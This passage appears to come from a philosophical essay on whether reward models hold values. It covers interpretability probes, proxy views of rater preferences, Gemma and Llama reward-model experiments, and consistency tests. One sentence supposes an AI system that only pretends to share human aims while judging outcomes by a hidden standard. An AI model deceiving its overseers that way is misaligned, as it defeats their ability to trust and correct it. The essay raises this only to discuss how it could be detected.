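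Evaluation and action can also occur in the same network. *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (2025) reports that a simple linear method, applied to a language model's internal states, told correct from incorrect mathematical reasoning about 80 percent of the time. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) found that a probe reading less than 1 percent of a layer's units did about as well as one reading the whole layer at predicting whether the model would answer correctly, even before the model had written anything.

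Xu and colleagues call these units "value neurons". When they switched off the top 1 percent in a single layer, accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 75 percent to 20 percent, averaged over four layers. Switching off the same number of random units made almost no difference. Factual recall, which they tested in only one layer, was largely unaffected. They describe this causal evidence as preliminary. "Value" here is the reinforcement learning term for expected reward, which in these experiments is the chance of getting the answer right, so it is closer to confidence than to caring about something. The units also belong to the model that acts, so they are not evidence about the values of a separate reward model.

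Whatever we decide about minds, we can argue on practical grounds for looking at reward models first. Suppose we define an AI system's values as the outcomes it ends up optimising for. If training pushes the system towards whatever a learned reward model scores highly, that reward model comes close to defining the system's values. It is also an ordinary network trained on examples, so researchers can directly test how it generalises to new cases. On this view, we gain little by asking whether the system "truly" cares, because we usually have no way to test it. Deception is an exception, because a system that only pretends to share our aims must evaluate outcomes by some other standard, and researchers would have to look inside the system to find it.

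This is a good reason to study reward models, but it doesn't show that the models themselves have values. A job description can define what an employee works towards without wanting anything. The claim about training is also too strong for current chatbots, because a reward model's scores are only one of the things that shape their behaviour.

### Generalized attitudes

Chalmers proposes a less demanding vocabulary as part of propositional interpretability, the project of explaining AI systems through their attitudes to propositions. Knowing which concepts are active isn't enough for this, because the concepts of killing and of humans could both be active in a system that aims to kill humans and in one that aims not to. The attitude matters too, since believing that lenders often refuse loans to some group is different from having this as a goal. Chalmers's ideal is a "thought log", a running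 record of a system's most relevant goals and judgements.

Many people think that only something with a mind can believe or desire, so Chalmers suggests "generalized" propositional attitudes, which don't require a mind. In this sense, even a thermostat can represent that the temperature is 60 degrees and aim for 70.

A reward model could easily have some attitudes of this kind, such as representing a reply as polite or as better than another reply. Whether it could have a generalized goal is less clear. A thermostat without its switch would only measure temperature, and a scalar reward model by itself similarly produces a score without acting on it. Chalmers says that most theories of mental content appeal to what information a state carries, to how the system uses it, or to both, and the classic condition on use for desires is much the same as Stalnaker's. His proposal therefore doesn't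 require a mind, but it still requires a goal to affect what the system does. An auditor who adopts his terms could say that a reward model evaluates replies in favour of freedom, but would need more evidence to say that it aims at freedom.

### The case for varied behavioural tests

*Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) argues that current methods for looking inside language models are too fragile to establish beliefs, desires or intentions. One reason is that researchers choose the concepts they look for. In the Othello research, probes gave very different results depending on whether researchers labeled squares as black or white, or as the current player's or the opponent's. A probe for truth could similarly be detecting what experts widely believe instead.

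Their main objection concerns states that resemble belief, such as acceptance. A barrister may accept during a trial that a client is innocent, and argue accordingly, without believing it. An accepted claim can guide behaviour, fit with other accepted claims and appear across many subjects, so it could satisfy much of what Herrmann and Levinstein require. Philosophers distinguish the two by changing the circumstances. Acceptance can shift when only the practical stakes change, whereas belief responds to evidence and stays much the same. Friedman and Duede doubt that probes, as researchers now use them, can detect this difference.

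*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) gives a more technical reason for caution about experiments that, like Nadaf's, swap activity between runs of a network. The internal states such an experiment reaches determine which explanations it can tell apart, regardless of its result.

Friedman and Duede would start by studying behaviour in many settings and using severe tests, which a system would almost certainly fail if the hypothesis about it were false. They describe work by Geng and colleagues, who asked language models questions such as whether to ban single-use plastics, then observed whether the models chose disposable or reusable utensils. After the models had debated or read about such topics, both their stated views and their choices shifted. Friedman and Duede note that we can report these shifts without deciding whether the models believe anything. They accept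 that results from one setting may not carry over to another, and consider this appropriate caution.

A scalar reward model can take only half of that test, because it can score statements for and against banning plastics but takes no actions to compare with those scores. Varying the prompts doesn't fully solve the problem either. Suppose an investigator presents the same factual question first as part of a pub quiz and then as part of a decision about a drug dose. The gap between the scores of the right and wrong answers may widen because raters care more about errors in medicine, even if the model treats the same answer as true in both cases. To find out whether it does, the investigator would have to check whether the internal tag for truth stayed the same while the scores changed. So for reward models, neither varied tests nor internal measurements are enough alone. Friedman and Duede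 could agree, since they want to combine the two and object mainly to starting with internal measurements.

### Findings that could change minds

Extending the example about Ana's job could provide this combined evidence. Moving her sister from Leeds to Bristol in the prompt tests whether the scores follow the facts, but it can't show how the model uses them. Chalmers describes probes that can decode whole propositions from a language model's internal state, such as that Greg lives in Italy. An investigator could look for a reward model's internal representation of where the sister lives and change it from Leeds to Bristol without changing the prompt. If the score for taking the job in Bristol then rose relative to the score for Leeds, something like a belief about the sister would be combining with something like a preference for closeness.

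That result should persuade many representationalists that the reward model has the inner state a value requires, especially if one internal direction for closeness had the same effect on questions about jobs, schools and retirement. Friedman and Duede would want the result to hold in long conversations and with different stakes, and to predict scores in settings that the investigator hadn't tried. Anyone who thinks a value must also lead to action would not be persuaded until the scores changed in response to their own consequences, or until the reward model became part of a system that chooses.

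The higher scores for closeness could equally have a different cause on each topic, such as affectionate words in replies about family and a preference for cautious advice in replies about jobs. A representationalist should then stop attributing the value, even if it still predicted the scores. A pure interpretationist could keep attributing it as long as the predictions held, but would have less reason to expect them to hold on a new topic.

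## The view that a reward model only passes on other people's preferences

Interpretationists and representationalists disagree about what a reward model would need in order to have values, but both look for the answer in the model itself. On the proxy view, the values belong to other people. Developers train a reward model to predict which replies raters would choose, so a high score for "freedom" means that people would pick it, and the preference is theirs. Similarly, a poll can show that 60 percent of voters want a new bridge without having any preference of its own.

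This view closely fits how reward models are trained, because the training penalty depends only on how well the scores predict the raters' choices. It also makes sense of findings that sound absurd as descriptions of a model's attitudes. For example, on this view, Ghate and colleagues' result about low life satisfaction is a prediction about which replies raters would choose.

The view can cover replies that no rater has compared. Lederman and Mahowald mention that a very precise thermometer can display a temperature nobody has ever thought about. The reading still represents that temperature, apparently because the makers intended every reading to represent a temperature. Developers likewise intend every score, including those for "love" and "freedom", as a prediction about raters.

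### Original and derived meaning

Philosophers use "intentionality" for the way beliefs, desires and some other things are about something. Ben's belief that the ferry will run is about the ferry, and its intentionality is called original (or intrinsic). The printed timetable is also about the ferry, but only because people write and read timetables, so its intentionality is called derived. Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?*, calls the claim that computers have only derived intentionality one of the most influential arguments against thinking machines.

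Searle (1980) notes in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* that we often say things like "The thermostat perceives changes in the temperature." He considers these statements metaphors, which we use because "in artifacts we extend our own intentionality". An adding machine displays a 4, but people have to interpret the shape as a number. In the paper's main thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following English rules for matching symbols by their shapes. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he understands none of them. Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

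If Searle is right, neither a pattern of scores nor anything the network computes could give the reward model a preference of its own. But a defender of the proxy view can allow that some AI systems have preferences and still deny that a network built to predict raters' judgments has any.

Dennett accepts that computers' intentionality is derived, but unusually, he argues that ours is too. In passages that Nanay quotes, he says that natural selection designed us as survival machines for our genes, and that a shopping list in the head has no more intrinsic intentionality than one on paper. Nanay objects that this requires natural selection to explain why we have the traits we have, which philosophers of biology dispute. Elliott Sober argued that it doesn't, because selection only eliminates. If a kitten has sharp teeth because of a mutation it inherited from its mother, the death of a blunt-toothed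 uncle doesn't help to explain the kitten's teeth. Karen Neander replied that selection can help explain such traits when changes accumulate over generations. This dispute leaves it in doubt whether people are like reward models, but it doesn't extend to reward models themselves, because training changes the network itself and doesn't merely eliminate its rivals.

Dennett (1993), in *Review of Searle, The Rediscovery of the Mind*, also attacks the sharp distinction between real and "as if" intentionality. If neuroscientists found a state in a spider's nervous system that seems to represent where a fly is, Searle would count it as a real representation only if the spider is conscious. Dennett asks how the neuroscientists are supposed to tell whether it is.

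If Dennett is right, getting their meaning from elsewhere doesn't by itself rule out a reward model's scores as opinions or values. But the scores could have meaning without the model wanting anything, just as the word "milk" on a shopping list means milk even though only the shopper wants it.

### Libraries and photocopiers

The proxy view also has a counterpart in the debate about language models. The psychologist Alison Gopnik calls them a "cultural technology", like a library or a printing press, and the writer Ted Chiang compares prompting one to searching a library. Lederman and Mahowald develop this idea before challenging it. In their example, a biographer writes "Shakespeare" and the word refers to the poet. The word on a photocopy of the page also refers to him, even if the page blew into the copier by accident. They call the meaning of the biographer's words basic and that of the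 copy derivative.

New sentences can also have derivative meaning. A program that replaces the names in human sentences might turn "Shakespeare was born in 1564" into "Barack Obama was born in 1564." The new sentence is false, and perhaps nobody has written it before, but it is meaningful because the program preserves the structure of the original. To test roughly whether a system passes on a property of its source, Lederman and Mahowald ask whether the output would have the property if the source had it, and lack it if the source didn't.

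Reward models should do fairly well on this test. If raters had consistently rejected polite replies, training would have lowered their scores. But a reward model that only passes on its raters' preferences should also be unaffected by other influences. A photocopier that added the word "freedom" to every page would still respond to the original, but it would no longer only be copying. We can look for such additions by keeping the raters' choices fixed and changing something else about the reward model.

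### Error instead of opinion

Suppose raters would choose "love" over "freedom" 60 times in 100, and a reward model's scores predict 45. On the proxy view, the prediction is wrong by 15 points, but the model doesn't prefer freedom, just as a poll that underestimates support for a bridge isn't an opponent of the bridge. If the errors keep going in the same direction, a defender of this view can call the model biased, meaning only that it is consistently inaccurate in that direction.

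We can speak of error only relative to some standard. In *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (1988), Dennett describes a drinks machine with a device that detects US quarters. Some worthless metal discs put the device into the same state as a quarter normally does. We call those cases mistakes only because the device's makers and users want it to detect quarters. If someone installs the device in Panama to accept quarter-balboas, which have the same weight and size, its usual response to a US quarter now counts as a mistake, although nothing inside the device has changed.

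The proxy view needs a similar standard for reward models. The obvious one is the choices raters made in the training comparisons, since the developers trained the model to predict them. But anyone can download an open reward model and use it for another purpose. Dennett (1990), in *The Interpretation of Texts, People and Other Artifacts*, argues that an inventor is "just another user" and has no final say over what an invention is for. For example, people now buy old flat irons as bookends.

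### Ten reward models and two dictionaries

In 2026, Christian and colleagues looked for an influence on scores that doesn't come from the raters. They tested ten leading open reward models, six built on Llama 3 and four on Gemma 2, with 54 questions. Half the questions asked for the "best", "greatest" or "most good" thing "ever", "of all time" or "in the world", combining these wordings with three ways of requesting a single word. The other half asked for the worst thing in the same ways.

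To avoid picking out striking words by eye, the researchers used two dictionaries that psychologists had compiled and validated. One lists words for agency, or individual goals, such as "success", "skills" and "ability", and words for communion, such as "love", "friends" and "family". The other covers the moral concerns of authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity. For each reward model and question, the researchers ranked the dictionary words by score and took the median rank of each category.

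On the positive questions, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did. The pattern reversed on the negative questions. The differences were moderate, with a Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the data) of 0.40 to 0.43. If the data follow bell curves, a random result from the higher group would be higher than a random one from the lower group about 61 or 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no difference. On the positive questions, Llama-based models also gave higher ranks to words for authority and fairness, and Gemma-based models to words for care, loyalty and sanctity.

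These results compare groups of models, so a group that ranks agency words higher than another group does may still rank communion words above them. Among tokens that all the models share, the Gemma-based models had on average 5 communion words and no agency words in their top ten, while the Llama-based models had 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words. The Llama-based models also ranked the communion words higher, at an average position of 3.75 against 6.67 for the agency words. They put agency higher than the Gemma-based models do, but "Llama-based reward models value agency over communion" is false as a summary of their top-ranked words.

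Comparing these ten models is not enough to determine where the difference comes from, because different developers built them with different data and methods, although some pairs share a developer.

### Tracing the difference to the base models

If the difference comes from the base models, it should appear before anyone trains a reward model. Christian and colleagues therefore gave the 54 questions to the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. They recorded the probability of each model replying with each of the 82 dictionary nouns that are single tokens in both vocabularies. Llama ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma did. The pretrained versions, which had not yet learned to follow instructions, showed the same difference, so later tuning by Google and Meta can't be its only source.

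They also asked which words differed most between the two language models, without using a dictionary, by computing the implicit reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. For a single prompt, this reward reduces to log q − log p, where p is the probability Gemma gives a word and q is the probability Llama gives it.

The trouble is that this formula gives extreme scores to words that neither model would ever say. Suppose Gemma gives a piece of junk text a probability of one in a trillion and Llama one in a hundred million. The log ratio is about 9.2. A real answer that rises from 10 percent in Gemma to 40 percent in Llama has a log ratio of only about 1.4. The researchers therefore multiplied the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

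weighted score = ½(p + q) · (log q − log p).

The real answer now scores about 0.35 and the junk about 0.00000005. To check the measure, they trained a copy of Gemma to answer with one of ten words connected with authority, such as "obedience" and "duty". When they compared this copy with the original, using the prompt format from training, those ten words ranked highest.

They then compared Llama 3.2 3B with Gemma 2 2B on the question about the greatest thing ever. Out of 85,517 shared tokens, "Freedom" had the highest weighted score and "Love" had the second lowest, above only a pair of asterisks used for formatting. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, which had up to 70 billion parameters. The gap generally grew with the size of either model.

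After the weighting, the "implicit reward" score measures how much the two models' answers differ. The term can mislead because the score is no longer the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. The match with the ten reward models suggests that they inherited the difference, but only a controlled training experiment can show that the choice of base model produces it.

### Training on identical comparisons

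Christian and colleagues ran that experiment by training reward models from the same small Gemma and Llama models, with identical comparisons and settings. In the run with about 77,000 comparisons, they saved the reward models every 1,000 steps and used each saved version to score the vocabulary. The gap between the two models on agency and communion was widest at the start and narrowed over the first four saved versions. It levelled off about a third of the way through training and never closed.

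The two models' rankings also became more similar. The Gemma-based model came to rank "choice" higher and "neighbors" and "volunteers" lower, while the Llama-based model came to rank "families" and "marriages" higher and "accuracy" and "decision" lower. A defender of the proxy view would expect this, since both models were learning to predict the same people's preferences.

The researchers also used a second collection of comparisons and varied the amount of data from 13,000 to 106,000 pairs. The choice of collection made little difference, but more data narrowed the gap, and closing most of it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more. But two published reward models, one built on Gemma and one on Llama, still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 comparisons. Their developers had used a method designed to preserve the base model's ability to write text, and this might also preserve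 its leanings. A reward model built on a third base model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B, leaned even more strongly towards communion than the Gemma-based one, and its gap with the Llama-based model persisted at the largest amount of data.

The evidence from these runs is limited because the results over the course of training come from one question, about the greatest thing ever. The runs also used low-rank adaptation, which saves computing resources by leaving the original weights fixed and learning a small correction to them. Retraining all the weights might erase more of the base model's influence.

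### Whose preferences does the base model add?

These experiments refute the strictest version of the proxy view, that the scores depend only on the raters, because two reward models trained on the same choices scored the same words differently. A looser version, that the scores are predictions about raters and can be wrong, is still consistent with these results. Two polling firms can weight the same interviews differently and publish different results, and we don't say that either poll has an opinion.

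A defender of the looser version still has to say which reward model is wrong. Christian and colleagues did not ask the raters their 54 questions, so the Gemma-based model could score communion too highly, the Llama-based one could score agency too highly, or both could be wrong. Asking raters the same questions under the original guidelines would show how far each model departs from the raters' answers.

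The base model's influence may only fill in what the comparisons leave out. Pollsters with few interviews in a town often use census data to improve their estimate, which is still an estimate of what the voters think. If reward models work the same way, those trained on the same comparisons should produce similar rankings of replies like those the raters saw, and differ mainly on unfamiliar ones such as single words. The shrinking gap fits this account, and so does the finding that reward models with similar results on RewardBench can rank value words differently. Researchers could test it directly by checking whether the two models' rankings differ less for ordinary replies held back from training than for single words.

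A defender of the proxy view might instead say that the reward model represents more people than we thought. The base model learned from human writing, so its lean towards freedom or love could belong to the people who wrote that text. Whether this reply works depends on why we call the reward model a proxy. If it is a proxy because of its purpose, as Searle's account of artefacts suggests, these writers don't count. Developers use the scores to predict what raters prefer, and nobody meant them to represent the writers' views, so the inherited lean is an error. If it is a proxy because preferences pass causally from people to scores, as in the library comparison, the writers may well count, even though nobody intended it.

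But the experiments don't provide the evidence that the causal reply needs. Under Lederman and Mahowald's test, the lean should change when the text changes. Christian and colleagues changed the whole base model, and Gemma and Llama differ in more than the text they were trained on. A better experiment would pretrain two otherwise identical networks on different collections of writing, then turn both into reward models using the same comparisons.

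Even if the lean did follow the text, it might not be a preference that anyone held. Crime reporters often write the word "murder", so a base model trained on their reports might make the word more probable, even though the reporters don't like murder. To count the writers among the people whose preferences are passed on, we would need to know that they praised freedom or love, not just that they often used the words.

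Mixing two groups' preferences can also produce a ranking that neither group holds. Suppose raters would score love at 3, freedom at 2 and success at 1, while scores based on the pretraining text would be 3 for freedom, 2 for success and 1 for love. If the reward model adds the two sets of scores, freedom gets 5, love 4 and success 3, which matches neither group's order. This doesn't refute the view, since a national average may not match any citizen either. But a pollster decides how to weight each group, whereas here the weights depend on the amount of preference data and the training method. The Gemma-based model would therefore represent one mixture of people after 13,000 comparisons and another after 106,000.

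The proxy view risks becoming impossible to refute. If it treats every departure from the raters' preferences as either an error or another group's preference, no score could count as evidence of the model's own values. But a tendency that came from the base model could still be the reward model's own, just as people's values are their own wherever they came from. The better argument for the proxy view is that predicting a preference is different from having one, which would apply even if the scores matched no human source. One objection to this argument comes from Dennett, who allows that a robot's states may change in response to its environment until its designers are no longer the best guide to what those states mean.

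The purpose-based version of the proxy view oddly implies that a reward model's scores can go from wrong to right without any change in the network. Christian and colleagues say that choosing a base model is as much a matter of values as of performance. Suppose a developer takes their advice and picks a Gemma-based reward model to get a warmer chatbot. If the model's high scores for communion words were errors when the aim was to predict raters, they are now correct because they are what the developer wants, just as the coin detector's response to balboas became correct in Panama. Someone who thinks that the reward model itself values communion would say that it did so all along.

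## What consistency an attribution needs

To say that a reward model valued communion all along is to claim more than that it gave a few high scores. We wouldn't say that Ana values her family if she praised or criticized them depending on how we phrased the question. Attributing a value therefore requires some consistency. Decision theorists usually start with transitivity, but scalar reward models satisfy it automatically because they rank responses by a single number, so it isn't evidence that they hold values.

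### What comes free

A reward model gives each reply to a prompt a single number, so the replies always form a complete order, in which any two either tie or one ranks higher. This would also be true if the model's reward head had random weights, or if we rolled dice once for each reply and wrote down the result.

A system could instead judge each pair of replies separately. If it tossed a coin for every pair, three replies would form a cycle (a beats b, b beats c, c beats a) a quarter of the time. With ten replies, the chance that its 45 verdicts would fit any ranking is about one in ten million. If such a system's verdicts did fit a ranking of ten replies, that would be good evidence that something other than chance produced them.

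A language model choosing between pairs of options can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so the transitivity of language models' preferences is an empirical finding. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models which of two states of the world they would prefer, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and presented each pair in both orders. Larger models had fewer cycles, and in the largest, fewer than 1 percent of triples were cyclic. Larger models also had firmer preferences across more pairs. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have value systems, and they warn against confusing these with a reward model's scores. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the axioms of rational choice as restrictions to test, "not mechanical consequences of the architecture".

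Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 language models carry out the tasks they chose. When the models chose between questions to answer, the more capable ones again tended to have fewer cycles in their choices, with a correlation of −0.67. But some models tended to pick the option in a particular position. When the options are in random order, a model that always picks the first one is in effect choosing at random. Leaving out the models with a strong position bias weakened the correlation to −0.60. With the same filter, the correlation for a set of occupational tasks was only −0.25, too weak to distinguish from no relationship. Wang and colleagues prefer the unfiltered figures because the choices are incoherent whatever the cause. But the cause matters for attribution, because a model with a position bias may still have a steady preference that appears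 when we average over both orders.

Some reward systems can produce cyclic preferences too. A pairwise preference model reads two replies together and predicts which one raters would choose. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a variant that represents each reply as an arrow. In the simplest case, where the arrows have length 1, the preference for one reply over another is the sine of the angle between their arrows, measured in a fixed direction. Three arrows spaced 120 degrees apart then form a cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors. Each reply beats the next by 0.87, so the model predicts that raters will choose it about 70 times in 100. No set of scalar scores can represent this cycle, because any ranking of the three replies gets only one or two of the three comparisons right. Zhang and colleagues found that Bradley-Terry reward models, which give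 each reply a scalar score, did no better than guessing on cyclic preferences.

If a pairwise judge's preferences contain no cycles, that is some evidence of an underlying order. It is no longer evidence if the developer has the judge compare every reply with one fixed reference, as NVIDIA does, because each reply then gets a single number, and ranking replies by a single number can't produce cycles.

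Comparing the sizes of the gaps doesn't test a scalar model either, because the gap between a and b plus the gap between b and c always equals the gap between a and c. Language models can fail the equivalent test. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six of them what a described user would pay for flights, apartments and hotel rooms. A model that answers $300 for one flight and $250 for another with the same listed price should also say that the second would have to be $50 cheaper to be equally attractive. The answers often disagreed by large amounts, and no single utility function fitted them. Ford and colleagues also note that a perfectly transitive order wouldn't guarantee that the amounts agree.

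### Tests that can fail

To learn anything from a scalar reward model's consistency, an auditor has to compare its scores across prompts, where arithmetic guarantees nothing. The free constant still differs from prompt to prompt, so the comparison has to use orders or gaps, not raw scores. Several tests meet this condition:

- Ask the opposite question. If a model values love above freedom, "love" should beat "freedom" as the greatest thing ever and lose to it as the worst.
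- Change the wording or layout but not the meaning. The order of the replies should survive.
- Replace single words with ordinary answers that lean the same way.
- Measure the same attitude by another method.
- Look at related attitudes. A model that values freedom should usually favour replies that defend free speech or the right to emigrate.

Passing one consistency test proves little. A reward model that gave every reply the same score would pass a test that rewords the question, because its ranking would never change, but it would fail a test that negates the question, where the ranking should reverse.

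### Negated questions

A reward model's preference may reverse only partly when the question is negated. Suppose the model scores "love" 1.2 higher than "freedom" as the greatest thing and 0.8 lower as the worst, so the gaps are 1.2 and −0.8. Half their difference is 1.0, the part of the preference that reverses with the question. Half their sum is 0.2, the part that stays the same, perhaps because "love" is the more common word. If the gaps were 1.2 and 1.0 instead, the reversing part would be only 0.1 and the constant part 1.1. Nearly all of the apparent preference for love would then be a preference for "love" as a reply, whichever question is asked. Christian and colleagues sorted tokens in a similar way in 2025, by the sum and the difference of their scores for "best" and "worst".

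Christian and colleagues' 2026 comparison of Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models gave mixed results. The contrast in words about care reversed on the negative questions, as did the contrasts in agency and communion. But the contrasts for authority, loyalty and sanctity didn't reverse. Llama-based models ranked authority words higher under both kinds of question, and Gemma-based models ranked loyalty and sanctity words higher under both. For fairness, the difference on the negative questions wasn't statistically significant.

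Judging by the negative questions, Gemma-based reward models seem to score loyalty words higher as one-word replies than Llama-based ones do, whatever the question. This doesn't support the conclusion that they value loyalty more, which an auditor might have reported after asking only about the best thing. The result could be misleading, though, because the dictionary of moral words lists vices as well as virtues. If a category pools "loyal" with "traitor", its median rank could stay the same even if the virtue and vice words swapped places. Scoring the virtue words separately would show whether this happened.

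People don't always pass the test either. Christian and colleagues describe an experiment with two holidays, one with striking attractions and drawbacks and the other unremarkable. People tend to pick the striking one both when asked which they would prefer and when asked which they would cancel. The usual explanation is that they focus on good features when asked a positive question and on bad features when asked a negative one.

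Similarly, when the question asked for the best thing, nine of the ten reward models gave scores that varied more among positive words than among negative words. When it asked for the worst thing, five models showed the opposite pattern. In ordinary preference collection, raters pick the better reply and never the worse one, and the researchers suspect that this makes reward models less sensitive to differences among bad replies. So a weak reversal may reflect a gap in training as much as the lack of a value.

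### Rewording and reformatting

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) took pairs of replies from RewardBench, where one reply is known to be better, and altered them in 28 ways that should not change which reply is better. They paraphrased prompts and replies, introduced typing errors, wrapped everything in quotation marks and appended irrelevant text. They tested seven scalar reward models and three generative ones, and accuracy fell for both types, in some cases to below chance. On mathematics problems, RewardBench always puts the right answer in a box and the wrong one under a heading. Swapping the two formats cut one model's accuracy from over 95 percent to 73 percent.

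Failures under paraphrase count more heavily against an attribution than failures under other alterations, because a preference for freedom shouldn't depend on a choice of synonyms. A reward model that fails on misspelt words or stray quotation marks may have misread the reply, just as someone can mishear a question on a bad phone line without changing their opinion. For a reward model that Wu and colleagues trained in the standard way, accuracy on chat fell by 5 points under paraphrase and by about 16 under the other alterations.

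Developers can also train for stability. Wu and colleagues added a penalty of α · (r(x,y) − r(x,y′))², where y′ is a paraphrase of the reply y. With the penalty, alterations reduced accuracy on chat by an average of 7.9 points, down from 15.3, and the model became more stable even under kinds of alteration absent from its training. However, its accuracy on unaltered safety questions dropped from 84.6 to 78.9 percent. A model that gave every reply the same score would have a penalty of zero, so training can increase stability without adding anything that resembles a value.

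*RMGAP* (2026) tests a related ability, choosing the reply that fits the style a prompt asks for. One prompt might ask for an exact legal definition of armed robbery, another for an explanation for a teenagers' safety workshop, and the prompts come with paraphrases. Four reward models, three of them from Skywork, picked the fitting reply in 65 to 70 percent of pairs. These errors concern the user's preference rather than the model's own, but tests that depend on small changes to the prompt are poorly suited to a model that often misses a preference stated there.

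How unstable a model appears also depends on how we measure it. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) studies reward models that score a robot's progress towards a goal. Its "score crossing rate" is the share of recordings that a model rates as a failure under one wording of the goal and a success under another. It also measures the fraction of rewordings that flip the original verdict. If each of ten paraphrases independently had a 5 percent chance of flipping the verdict, this second measure would average 5 percent, but about 40 percent of recordings would show a crossing. An auditor who reports that a preference "changed under rewording" should say how many rewordings they tried.

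Rounding in the computer's arithmetic can change a reward model's decisions even when the wording stays the same. Ghazaryan and Dönmez rescored identical inputs, changing only how many the computer processed at once, which slightly alters the rounding. This flipped between 2 and 20 percent of decisions in their pronoun test, depending on the model. Rounding may therefore also explain some of the changes that followed an added instruction in that test. Score gaps small enough for rounding to reverse should count as ties.

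*Mind the Gap* (2026) argues that forcing a language model to choose between two options hides the difference between a preference, indifference and uncertainty. When models could decline to take sides on abstract questions about values, their remaining answers matched their forced choices in concrete scenarios much better than when they had to pick a side on both. When they could also decline in the scenarios, many answered "Depends" or "Equal Preference" so consistently that the match vanished. A scalar reward model's ranking is always a forced choice, because even a gap of 0.001 puts one reply first. An auditor can have the reward model score "It depends" as a third reply, and should hesitate to attribute an opinion if that reply scores highest.

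### Longer answers, other measures and related attitudes

The evidence that preferences among single words carry over to full answers is limited. In 2025, Christian and colleagues used a search algorithm to find high-scoring sequences of various lengths, including two and nine tokens, and they report that these showed the same broad patterns as single words. They call this result preliminary. An optimised string of nine tokens is very different from a paragraph of advice, and a fairer test would have the Gemma-based and Llama-based models score ordinary replies on a topic such as leaving home for a distant job.

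Different measures of gender bias are hard to compare. Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested 16 dedicated reward models on WinoGender, a pronoun test, and StereoSet, a test of stereotypical sentences. On StereoSet, 12 significantly favoured gender stereotypes and none favoured the reverse. On WinoGender, six leaned male, four leaned female and six showed no clear lean. Three of the six with no clear lean still favoured gender stereotypes on StereoSet. The strength of a model's bias on one test poorly predicted its strength on the other. The rank correlation was 0.38, which could easily be due to chance.

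The two tests may be measuring different attitudes to gender, or the same attitude through score differences too small to interpret, so it would be hasty to conclude that the models' attitudes are unstable. A model that scored "he" higher for engineers and "she" higher for nurses would be thoroughly stereotyped, but it could look balanced in the pronoun test's overall figures. The average size of the gap for each occupation should reveal the stereotyping. ArmoRM's gap was only 0.002, but all of its scores are tiny. Their variance was below 0.001 in the 2025 single-word experiment, so a gap of 0.002 isn't obviously negligible.

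One Skywork model chose the stereotypical sentence in about 51 percent of StereoSet pairs because opposite leanings cancelled out. It chose that sentence in 64 percent of pairs about gender and 58 percent about professions, but only 43 percent about race and 40 percent about religion. It would be false to say that the model is neutral about stereotypes or that it opposes them. The model is incoherent if stereotyping is treated as a single attitude, but it has a moderate lean in each category if the four are treated as separate attitudes.

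Checking related attitudes can show that a description is wrong. InternLM2-7B, another of the models studied closely, appeared to oppose stereotypes because it chose the anti-stereotypical sentence over the stereotypical one in 59 percent of pairs. If it did oppose them, it should also prefer anti-stereotypical sentences to irrelevant ones. But when the irrelevant sentences were matched for length, it chose them slightly more often, in about 52 percent of pairs. A tendency to avoid the subject altogether would explain both results better than opposition to stereotypes does.

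### When the first question never asked

The largest change that Ghazaryan and Dönmez report comes from a test of everyday morality. Each pair in the test contains two short first-person accounts, one of an acceptable action and one of an unacceptable action, and the reward model scores each account as a reply to a prompt. When the prompt was "Is the following action morally acceptable", INF-ORM-70B, which had the highest RewardBench score of the five models studied closely, scored the acceptable action higher in only 39.4 percent of properly matched pairs. With the prompt "Describe, in the first person, an action that is morally acceptable," it did so in 99.6 percent.

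The original prompt calls for a "yes" or "no", so an account of returning a lost wallet answers it no better than an account of stealing one, and moral preferences would give a rater little reason to choose either. Only the revised prompt turns the accounts into answers that can be morally better or worse. The difference between the model's choices on the two prompts therefore need not mean that its moral preferences are unstable. A lack of moral knowledge is also an unlikely explanation, because the same model preferred the story in which someone follows a social norm in about 90 percent of pairs from another dataset.

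A test of which situation is more pleasant had the same flaw. When the prompt asked for a pleasant situation, instead of asking whether "the following situation" was pleasant, INF-ORM-70B's accuracy rose from 41.7 to 69.3 percent. All five models improved but still got between a fifth and a third of the pairs wrong, so the original wording explained only some of their errors.

An auditor could abuse this reasoning by dismissing every unwelcome result, saying that the prompt didn't really pose the question. One safeguard is to have people who haven't seen the scores decide which prompts make the replies answers to the same question. Another is to try each prompt on uncontroversial items first. If a model doesn't rank helping a neighbour above robbing one under a given prompt, its results with that prompt on abortion or the minimum wage aren't evidence of its opinions. Even a sensible prompt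 can fail. The researchers also tried longer moral stories from Reddit, and the models separated acceptable from unacceptable behaviour only slightly better than chance under either prompt.

InternLM2-7B's results on stereotypes are harder to classify. Ghazaryan and Dönmez first presented the opening sentence as if a user had typed it into a chat, then added an instruction to continue the text. With the instruction, the model chose anti-stereotypical sentences about 45 percent of the time, down from 59, and irrelevant sentences over stereotypical ones 13 percent of the time, down from 56. Both prompts make sense, but they set different tasks. Someone might think that an assistant shouldn't answer a remark about a Hispanic professor with a slur, and still expect a story to continue with a stereotype. Both results can support an attribution, as long as each attribution mentions its setting.

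### Settings, language models and people

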